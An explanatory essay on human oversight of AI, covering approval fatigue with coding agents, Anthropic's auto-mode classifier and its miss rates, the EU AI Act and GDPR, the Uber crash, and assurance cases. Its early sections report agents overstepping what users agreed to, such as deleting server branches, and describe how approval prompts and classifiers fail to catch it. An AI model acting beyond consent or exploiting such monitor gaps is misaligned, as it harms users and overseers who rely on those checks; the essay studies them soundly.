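Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan assumed such a decline, but starting from 100%. At six seconds per prompt, a user reaches 50 in five minutes. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

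Caution is also warranted because the testers, working in an artificial environment, had nothing of their own to lose, and because Anthropic sells a product that is more attractive with fewer interruptions. Developers looking after their own live database would probably read more carefully, but it is hard to believe this would close a gap of 75 percentage points, and Grigorev did have his own database to lose.

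Many users turn off approval prompts before they tire of them. Anthropic reports that 62% have used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. According to The Decoder's coverage of Anthropic's February 2026 research on agent autonomy, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise over the same period, from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%.

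Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users move from in the loop to on the loop, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be a better use of their time, but a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many harmful steps they failed to interrupt. In one evening, Grigorev both interrupted the agent and let a harmful step through.

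Brandwine's account of approval fatigue matches the tester study. He says people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do the job well at first, then adequately, and soon poorly. He compares them to hospital nurses who answer every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency. These are a senior engineer's observations, and The Next Web reports no measurements from Amazon to support them.

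### What developers use instead

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. As Anthropic's earlier post describes it, auto mode lets the agent read files and make edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

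The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to make a bad decision. A human reviewer, by contrast, usually sees the agent's reasons next to the approval button. The reason Grigorev's agent gave helped persuade him.

When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it let through about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

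The 89% in the tester study came from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, which are presumably easier to catch than the 52 real cases. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that it missed 11% of even those commands.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model did the grading. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, though it comes from real projects.

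Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers are using). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also advises developers to require human approval for irreversible actions. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and blamed an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

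This advice describes a different task from the one that produced the 13.6% catch rate. A senior engineer who reviews one finished change knows that it matters and has time to investigate, while the testers had a stream of small prompts and no warning that one was dangerous. It is reasonable to expect the engineer to do better, but neither company has published a catch rate for such reviews.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record that the agent acted for a named employee. That employee remains responsible for what the agent does, even without approving each step. This should make people more careful about which agents they deploy and what access they give them. It does little to stop a bad command once the agent is running, so Amazon also limits agents' permissions.

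Other developers still require human approval, but only in certain situations. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and wherever users set their own boundaries. This approach is often paired with *graduated autonomy*, in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals.

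Graduated autonomy needs a measure of reliability that doesn't come from the approvals themselves. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and its reviewer catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones and approves everything else. The record will contain about three refusals and 997 approvals. A manager who reads this as a 0.3% failure rate will relax the requirements for an agent that proposes dangerous actions 2% of the time.

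### When agents work with other agents

Several agents working together make more requests, and each request is harder to judge. According to Anthropic, when one agent delegates part of a job to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally go, so anyone who checks only the second agent sees a task that looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier both when the first agent hands over the work and when the second returns it.

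*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems. Oversight is saturated when decisions arrive faster than people can make them. In the example of ten agents, that happens at 120 requests an hour, which is the number two agents send.

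What an organisation can do about saturation depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. When one organisation governs all the agents, it can slow or pause them until its reviewers catch up. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each can stop only its own agents. For example, if an insurer's agent settles repair bills with agents run by garages, the insurer can hold back its own payments while a person reviews them, but the garages' agents may keep sending bills. On the open internet, there is no central authority, and the insurer may not know whose agents it is dealing with.

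Reid and colleagues offer this as a framework for deciding which controls are available, and they don't estimate how much load real teams can handle. But their distinction shows that the simplest response to overload, making the agents wait, is safe only if nothing else changes in the meantime.

### Whether better design can rescue the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues agree that current approval gates fail, but they blame the design. They argue that developers build agents to display their processing in the system's own terms, when the display should help the overseer understand and stay alert. They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capability, and they list changes that could help.

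| Proposal | What would change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | Users record their own decision before seeing the agent's | Similar obstacles helped online workers given bad advice, but answering first did not help physicians with heart sounds |
| Offer alternatives | Users choose between options instead of accepting or refusing one | An argument from earlier research, with no trial on agents |
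| Review in batches | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Indirect: Claude Code users reject far more plans than single actions |
| Plant known errors | Missed errors trigger a break, a change of task or retraining | Planted targets made people find more rare targets, with more false alarms |
| Separate the roles | Nobody oversees output they benefit from approving | A conceptual argument, following Sterz and colleagues |

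Some of these would have helped with the branches. A prompt could have let the user choose between deleting only the local copies, deleting the 14 listed branches on the server, and deleting nothing. Choosing takes a few seconds and reveals the decision that the agent had made silently. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" That would suit a rare and serious decision, but a person asked it 600 times an hour would start clicking past it.

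Batch review reduces interruptions, but it works only if the agent's changes can wait or be undone. A programmer can inspect 40 edited files at the end of an hour and reject them all, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent. A bank can separate the roles, but someone working alone at home has no colleague to hand the approval prompts to.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that organisations watch for signs that an overseer has stopped paying attention, such as review times falling while approvals stay constant, or the reviewer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers would also learn to game the measure, for example by leaving a prompt open for 20 seconds before approving it.

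One argument against expecting users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. Anthropic's figures suggest that users are adapting by turning off approval prompts.

Better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, can help, and Mitchell and colleagues propose several. But a tired person may not read the explanation, and better tools don't shorten working hours. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that nobody has yet shown that better training can make oversight unnecessary, and that users' ratings are a poor guide because people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

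The tester study sets a higher bar for redesigned prompts than any of these objections. Even if new prompts tripled the testers' catch rate, it would rise only to about 41%, less than half the classifier's. Redesigned prompts would have to work extraordinarily well to justify asking a person to spot a plainly destructive command. They are more likely to help establish what the user agreed to, which is where the classifier is weakest. The user knows whether "old branches" included the ones on the server, and can answer a prompt that asks exactly that without having to find an error.

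## What the law asks of human overseers and who takes the blame

Developers can replace approval prompts that users click through, but the European Union's AI Act will require employers, banks and public authorities to assign people to oversee the high-risk AI systems they use. Article 14 requires the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The *deployer*, which uses the system, must choose and equip those people under Article 26.

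Neither duty applies yet. Many organisations would have had to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to technical standards that weren't ready.

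The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. The amendment did not change the stricter rule in Article 26 that overseers of high-risk systems must have the necessary training.

### Five abilities

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. An example from Gaube and colleagues helps show what each would take. Suppose a recruiter has to oversee an AI system that assesses job applicants from their self-recorded video answers to interview questions. One part of the system transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each new applicant from 0 to 100% fit.

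She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. To understand its limitations, she would need its error rates for different kinds of applicants, which the provider may not have. If 30 of the 1,000 earlier applicants had a strong regional accent and the system misjudged three of them, the true error rate for that group could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. To monitor the system, she would also need someone to calculate average scores for her, because a recruiter who opens one application at a time can't see that women's averages fell after last month's update.

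The recruiter must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could probably satisfy that wording with an on-screen warning, but awareness isn't enough to prevent over-reliance, since physicians followed planted errors even after 20 hours of training about such errors. To know whether she relies on the system too much, the recruiter would have to know when it was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that people often don't know what the unbiased outcome would have been. For example, an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

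Article 14 also covers fundamental rights, so the recruiter has to look for unfair scores as well as inaccurate ones. The provider may have designed the system to recommend equal shares of men and women, while the recruiter thinks fairness means making equally few mistakes about each. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the provider's interpretation would bind her. They also conclude that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias affected a decision.

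To interpret the output correctly, she needs to know what the score measures. A score of 62% could measure the estimated chance that an applicant will do the job well, or how closely the applicant resembles people earlier recruiters liked. The second kind of score would reproduce those recruiters' prejudices. An explanation of which answers raised the score wouldn't necessarily tell her which kind she had.

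She must be able to disregard, override or reverse the score. The software can provide a button for this, but she also needs time to form her own opinion. If 200 people apply and each video lasts 15 minutes, watching them all takes 50 hours. She may also need protection from the consequences of an override. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, but that the systems penalise that person.

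The last ability is to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving. But when the recruiter stops a hiring system, its earlier rejections still stand and the vacancy still has a deadline. A safe state would require a list of everyone the system had rejected and colleagues ready to assess applicants by hand.

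Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check helps only if the two people don't make the same mistake, and two officers comparing the same similar faces might both make it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exceptions may apply where people most need the second check.

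None of these provisions sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The provider must enable people to oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not have to show that they have ever caught an error.

### What the deployer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Training improves a person's knowledge of the system, and authority gives them the power to change the result. The article doesn't mention time or conflicts of interest. A regulator could read "support" as including enough time, but an employer could read it as requiring only access to a help desk.

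Deployers must monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a hiring dispute, because an applicant who learns of possible discrimination after eight months may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the evidence, unless another law required the employer to keep the logs longer.

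*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that compliance teams tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show that the recruiter has a manager, but not that she has the authority to reject the system's recommendation or that she ever does.

### Testing whether oversight works

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* why neither a checklist nor an experiment is enough for an auditor who wants better evidence.

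A checklist turns Article 14 into items such as whether the overseer is adequately trained and whether there is a stop button. It takes few resources, but it can show that an organisation has followed every step without showing whether the overseer stops any errors. An auditor could have ticked both items for Grigorev, because he taught Terraform and had already interrupted his agent once that evening. More items, such as a maximum shift length, would help, but Langer and colleagues note that the list of possible items is endless.

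In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers counted the errors they caught and their correct overrides. To estimate a catch rate of around 90% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 140 errors. If the system makes one error in 100 outputs, overseers would have to review about 14,000 outputs. Planting errors is quicker, but someone must first decide what counts as an error, which is difficult when the question is whether a score was fair. The result may not apply to another workplace, or to the same one after the provider updates the system or the overseer changes jobs.

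Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist and running an experiment only where it gives no clear answer. This would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be safer to choose systems for experiments by how much harm their errors could do. Langer and colleagues also warn that until there are concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and small businesses without a compliance department won't know whether theirs does.

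### Meaningful human involvement

People in the EU already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

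The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person who merely clicks "confirm", so that the article doesn't apply. European data protection authorities ruled this out in guidance adopted in 2018, which requires the human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. That last condition is demanding, because a reviewer who considers all the data has redone much of the system's work.

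*Better together*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, cites two judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice linked fairness to human intervention. One concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks made the final loan decisions, but they almost always refused applicants with low scores. In 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank employee make the final decision therefore doesn't take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the employee nearly always follows the score. But frequent agreement can't be the whole test, because a careful reviewer would also usually agree with an accurate system.

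The other judgment, from 2022, concerned software that searches airline passengers' data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff have to review each match individually, and the court noted that at least five in six of the people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 had been matched wrongly. Human review caught many errors in this case. The staff could compare a match with other records, errors were common, and reviewing matches was their job.

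Outside the EU, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes the test into statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also permits many more automated decisions than the GDPR does, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People must be able to learn about a significant decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Human review can therefore come after the decision, which gives the reviewer a specific complaint to investigate but helps only people who complain. Langer and colleagues list Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific rules.

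### An experiment with biased advice

Both the AI Act and the GDPR rely on human intervention to protect people against discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, tested this with professionals. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants, who did timed sums and played a game in which they chose how much money to return to a lender. The researchers then trained AI models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

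Then 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to receive no advice, 474 to receive advice from the fair AI and 477 to receive advice from the generic one. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

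In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, 60% of participants said they preferred German applicants, and some overrode the fair AI to suit such preferences. Human overseers can therefore fail to stop a system's bias and can also add bias when the system has none.

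The generic models also predicted performance better. In the hiring task, they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the fair ones, so anyone paid by results had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory advice. This makes the experiment a harsher test than asking people to be fair, but many workplaces have the same conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

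The sums were only a few euros, and the tasks came from private business. Caseworkers who decide on benefits have no profit motive and can often ask for more information, so they might do better. A government that relies on them to correct a biased system would still need evidence that they do.

### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies, including the GDPR and rules in Canada and Washington State. Green argues that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms.

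Imagine a benefits agency wants to buy software that predicts fraud. Critics object that it wrongly flags too many honest claimants. The agency replies that the software only advises and a caseworker makes every decision. This answers the objection only if caseworkers catch most of the false flags, but a policy that merely requires a caseworker doesn't make the agency check whether they do. The agency gets its software, and the vendor can blame the caseworker for any wrong decision. Green therefore considers such policies worse than ineffective, because without the promise of oversight the agency would have had to defend the software itself.

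Under the *institutional oversight* that Green proposes, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. The public must then be able to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if that process approves it.

In the fraud example, the agency could test caseworkers on old claims with known outcomes, some of them wrongly flagged. If they cleared only a third of the honest claimants, the agency could no longer cite their review as a reason to accept inaccurate software. It would have to improve the software, redesign the review or abandon the plan.

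Green's proposal has two drawbacks. The caseworkers' unaided decisions may be worse than the algorithm's, and claimants would have to live with them while the agency gathered evidence. Voters could also approve a harmful system, particularly if it mostly affects an unpopular minority. Comparing the algorithm with the existing process would address the first problem, but courts would still have to protect the minority. Neither objection undermines Green's main point that an agency relying on human review to make a system acceptable should have to show that the review works.

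### Different jobs and one person to blame

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price trace part of the problem to laws that require a human without specifying the human's role. They distinguish nine such roles, which the benefits agency can illustrate.

| Role | What the person does at the agency |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Overturns wrong or biased decisions |
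| Resilience | Takes over when the system fails |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person, for example by listening |
| Accountability | Bears responsibility for the decision |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that human values had a place in the process |
| Friction | Slows decisions down |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that automation would have removed |
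| Interface | Helps claimants to use the system |

A person can succeed in one role and fail in another. A caseworker may make claimants feel heard without correcting any errors. The roles can also conflict, as when an agency expects the same person to slow decisions down and clear a backlog. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to choose the roles deliberately and give people what they need to perform them. They also criticise the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, since it may combine their weaknesses.

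The accountability role is the easiest to fill, because an organization only has to name someone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

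On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the manufacturer's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. It had also programmed that system to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

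Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

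The safety driver was partly to blame, since an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. Uber also faced some consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family. But Uber had assigned one person to long, dull hours of watching a car that usually drove itself, and research since the 1940s had shown that people's attention fails at such work. The driver was criminally charged, but the people who designed her task were not.

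The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so it doesn't directly make the recruiter liable when she misses a discriminatory score. Her employer could still discipline her for approving it. Records of her training and authority to override would help the employer show that it complied with Article 26, but they would also make the mistake look like hers.

### Designing for overseers who fail

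In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies make the same assumption about politicians, which is why they have elections, courts and limited terms of office. Laux proposes six similar principles for oversight: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability before courts or other bodies, and transparency.

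In the hiring system, these principles would require the recruiter to give reasons when she accepts a score as well as when she overrides it. Her appointment as overseer would expire unless someone reviewed and renewed it. A colleague would join her for the hardest decisions, and applicants could appeal the result to someone outside the department.

Laux also separates two kinds of oversight. In one, the decision can't be made without the person, as when the recruiter makes every job offer herself. In the other, the person corrects a decision the system has already made. If the recruiter makes the offers, the employer needs to check that she thinks independently. If she only corrects the system's decisions, the employer needs to make sure the doubtful cases reach her.

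This arrangement is a better basis for a law than telling one person to remain aware of her biases, because it doesn't depend on her always succeeding. But it is expensive, and its principles come from democratic theory rather than from trials with overseers. Written reasons can also become a formality, especially if the recruiter asks an AI system to draft them.

### Military decisions

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and governments' promises about those systems are much less specific. In November 2024 the United States and China made a narrow promise in writing. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes a White House statement that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

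In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That month, Xi Jinping also brought Donald Trump the principle that AI should be "always under human control", according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

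After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on television a much broader understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of it. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Bessent also said that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

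These versions would allow different things. The first covers a drone choosing which vehicle to follow, while the others may not. Under the last version, a person could approve the start of an operation and leave every later choice of target to software. Bessent's remarks don't settle which version the two leaders meant. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

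Any written agreement would have to define "involved". If software proposes 200 targets and an officer has an hour to approve them, the officer has 18 seconds for each. The officer probably sees only the evidence the software selected, and may answer to a commander who wants the operation to go ahead. That officer is still involved in every decision and would satisfy all three of Bessent's versions.

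## Building the case for safety before a system is used

An officer who has 18 seconds to approve a target can't make up for a bad targeting system, so somebody has to judge the system before the officer uses it. Makers of aircraft, reactor controls and medical devices already do this with an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a top claim about the system to subclaims and evidence. When the top claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a *safety case*.

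### From hazards to requirements

The process Bloomfield and Rushby describe starts with a system's *hazards*, the circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm. For a hospital pump that drips a painkiller into a patient's vein, engineers go through the outputs and ask what would happen if each one came late, was wrong or never came. A flow rate that is too high could stop the patient's breathing. For AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions such as whether an output might be a lie or biased. Engineers can miss hazards this way, especially when a system does something new and there are no past accidents to learn from.

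They then change the design to remove each hazard or make it less likely, which can create new hazards. An automatic shut-off prevents an overdose but could leave a patient in pain. The result is a list of *requirements*, which state what the pump must bring about in the world, such as that no patient receives more than a safe amount in an hour. Requirements depend on assumptions about the surroundings, such as that nurses enter a patient's weight in kilograms. Boeing's four-second assumption about 737 MAX pilots was another. Bloomfield and Rushby say identifying these assumptions is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job.

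A *specification* turns the requirements into defined behaviour, such as "stop the motor when the last hour's total reaches 10 ml", and programmers write software to match it. The engineers must then show four things.

| What they must show | For the pump |
|---|---|
| The requirements keep people safe | 10 ml an hour is safe for every patient a nurse might connect |
| The specification meets the requirements | Stopping the motor at 10 ml does limit what the patient receives |
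| The software meets the specification | The software stops the motor at 10 ml whatever the nurse has typed |
| The rest of the software does no harm | The code that draws the screen can't restart the motor |

In principle, engineers can check everything with perfect accuracy except the requirements. Checking whether the requirements keep people safe always takes some judgement, because it depends on patients and nurses.

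### A small assurance case

An assurance case for the pump could start like this.

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The pump overdoses a patient in at most one infusion in a million | The two subclaims |
| Subclaim 1 | The limit is wrong for the patient in at most one infusion in two million | Clinical studies of the drug, and a trial in which nurses set up the pump |
| Subclaim 2 | The software lets the total pass the limit in at most one infusion in two million | A proof about the program, and tests of the finished pump |

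The two subclaims allow one overdose in two million each, which adds up to one in a million.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step of such an argument to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. A step fails this test if both subclaims could be true and the top claim false. Here, the software could order the motor to stop at the limit while a worn valve keeps dripping. More evidence for the two subclaims wouldn't help, because neither mentions the valve. The engineers would have to widen subclaim 2 to cover the whole pump and find evidence about valves.

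The evidence also has to support the numbers claimed. If 50 nurses set up the pump and none makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 120,000 times the rate in subclaim 1. The manufacturer would need much better evidence, or a design that depends less on what the nurse types.

### Why testing alone is not enough

More testing can't be the whole answer to serious failures, although people often say afterwards that the manufacturer should have done more of it. Bloomfield and Rushby show why with simple arithmetic. In a passenger aircraft, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that type, which works out at about one failure per billion hours.

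Suppose engineers run a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it. The chance that it will run for another n hours without a failure is then only about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat every constant failure rate as equally plausible before the test, which gives

chance of no failure in the next m hours = n ÷ (n + m)

After a system has run in testing for some time without a failure, the chance that it will run for equally long again without one is one half. After 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, the chance of another 10,000 hours without a failure is 1,000/11,000, or 9%. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would still take more than a century. Passengers need better than even odds, and a 99% chance would require 99 times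 as much testing.

The public may demand more safety than engineers expect. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenth as many deaths, 320, would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them.

Testing is practical for less demanding bounds. A bound of one failure in 1,000 hours can be tested in about six weeks on one machine. But the tests must be a random sample of real use, run in conditions that match it, and there must be a reliable way to judge whether each result is right. That is difficult for many AI systems, including the one that summarised the witness statements.

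### What prior confidence adds

Regulators certify aircraft without waiting 115,000 years. The calculation above assumed that the engineers knew only the test results, but they learn much more from a good assurance process. Suppose that, after examining the design and how it was built, they are 95% confident that the system has no dangerous faults. If they are right, it will never fail dangerously. Otherwise, assume that it fails at whatever constant rate makes the forecast worst. The chances after n failure-free hours of testing are as follows.

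| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Chance of another n hours without failure | Chance of another 10n hours without failure |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 95% | At least 99% | At least 96% |

This is a simplified version of *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bloomfield and Rushby use to argue that, after strong assurance, n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely.

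Most of that 96% comes from the engineers' confidence before the test. If they are 95% sure that the system has no faults, they are already at least 95% sure that it won't fail. An organisation that convinces itself of the 95% without good evidence will therefore be reassured by almost any failure-free test.

If prior confidence is too weak, more testing may not help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers tests whose results may depend on one another. A thousand successful pump tests with the same size of syringe may amount to little more than one test. Unless the engineers have other evidence to rule out this kind of dependence, further successes may not raise their confidence.

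Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the testing further by making the safety claim in stages. A new aircraft type doesn't need a billion safe hours in its first year. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours between them, 10,000 hours of testing is enough, and ten copies could complete that in six weeks. The first year's flying then provides the evidence for the next year, when more aircraft are in service. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider it ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

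The method also works only if the future resembles the past, and a software update can change how the system behaves. A company that replaces its AI model every few months would have to show each time that the old record still applies, or start a new one.

### Why AI components rarely earn it

Engineers can be confident in the pump's software because they can explain why it stops the motor and point to the lines of code that do it. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Its developers hope that a network that works on the training examples will work on all similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that there are no strong methods to guarantee this.

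Suppose the manufacturer replaces the fixed limit with a network that reads a patient's chart and chooses the dose. The engineers can report that it chose well for 10,000 past patients, but they can't explain why it must choose well for the next one. They therefore lose most of their prior confidence and must rely on the test results.

Researchers can prove that some neural networks won't change their answer when an image changes slightly, but Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods work only for relatively simple systems, not for the part of a self-driving car that recognises objects. Such a proof also wouldn't show that the original answer was right. Other researchers have linked groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this work but consider it far from sufficient for assurance. They wrote this in June 2025, and better interpretability methods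 would weaken their argument.

They don't rule out using AI in dangerous settings. They would claim as little as possible for the AI component and put a guard around it that is simple enough to justify a level of confidence that the AI can't.

### A program with a proof

When engineers can write a precise specification, formal verification gives them much stronger evidence than testing, because a proof covers every input that the specification mentions and a test tries only some. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a person or an AI system writes a program, a statement about it and a proof. A small piece of software called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if every step follows.

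de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved the new version correct. The main theorem covers any data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

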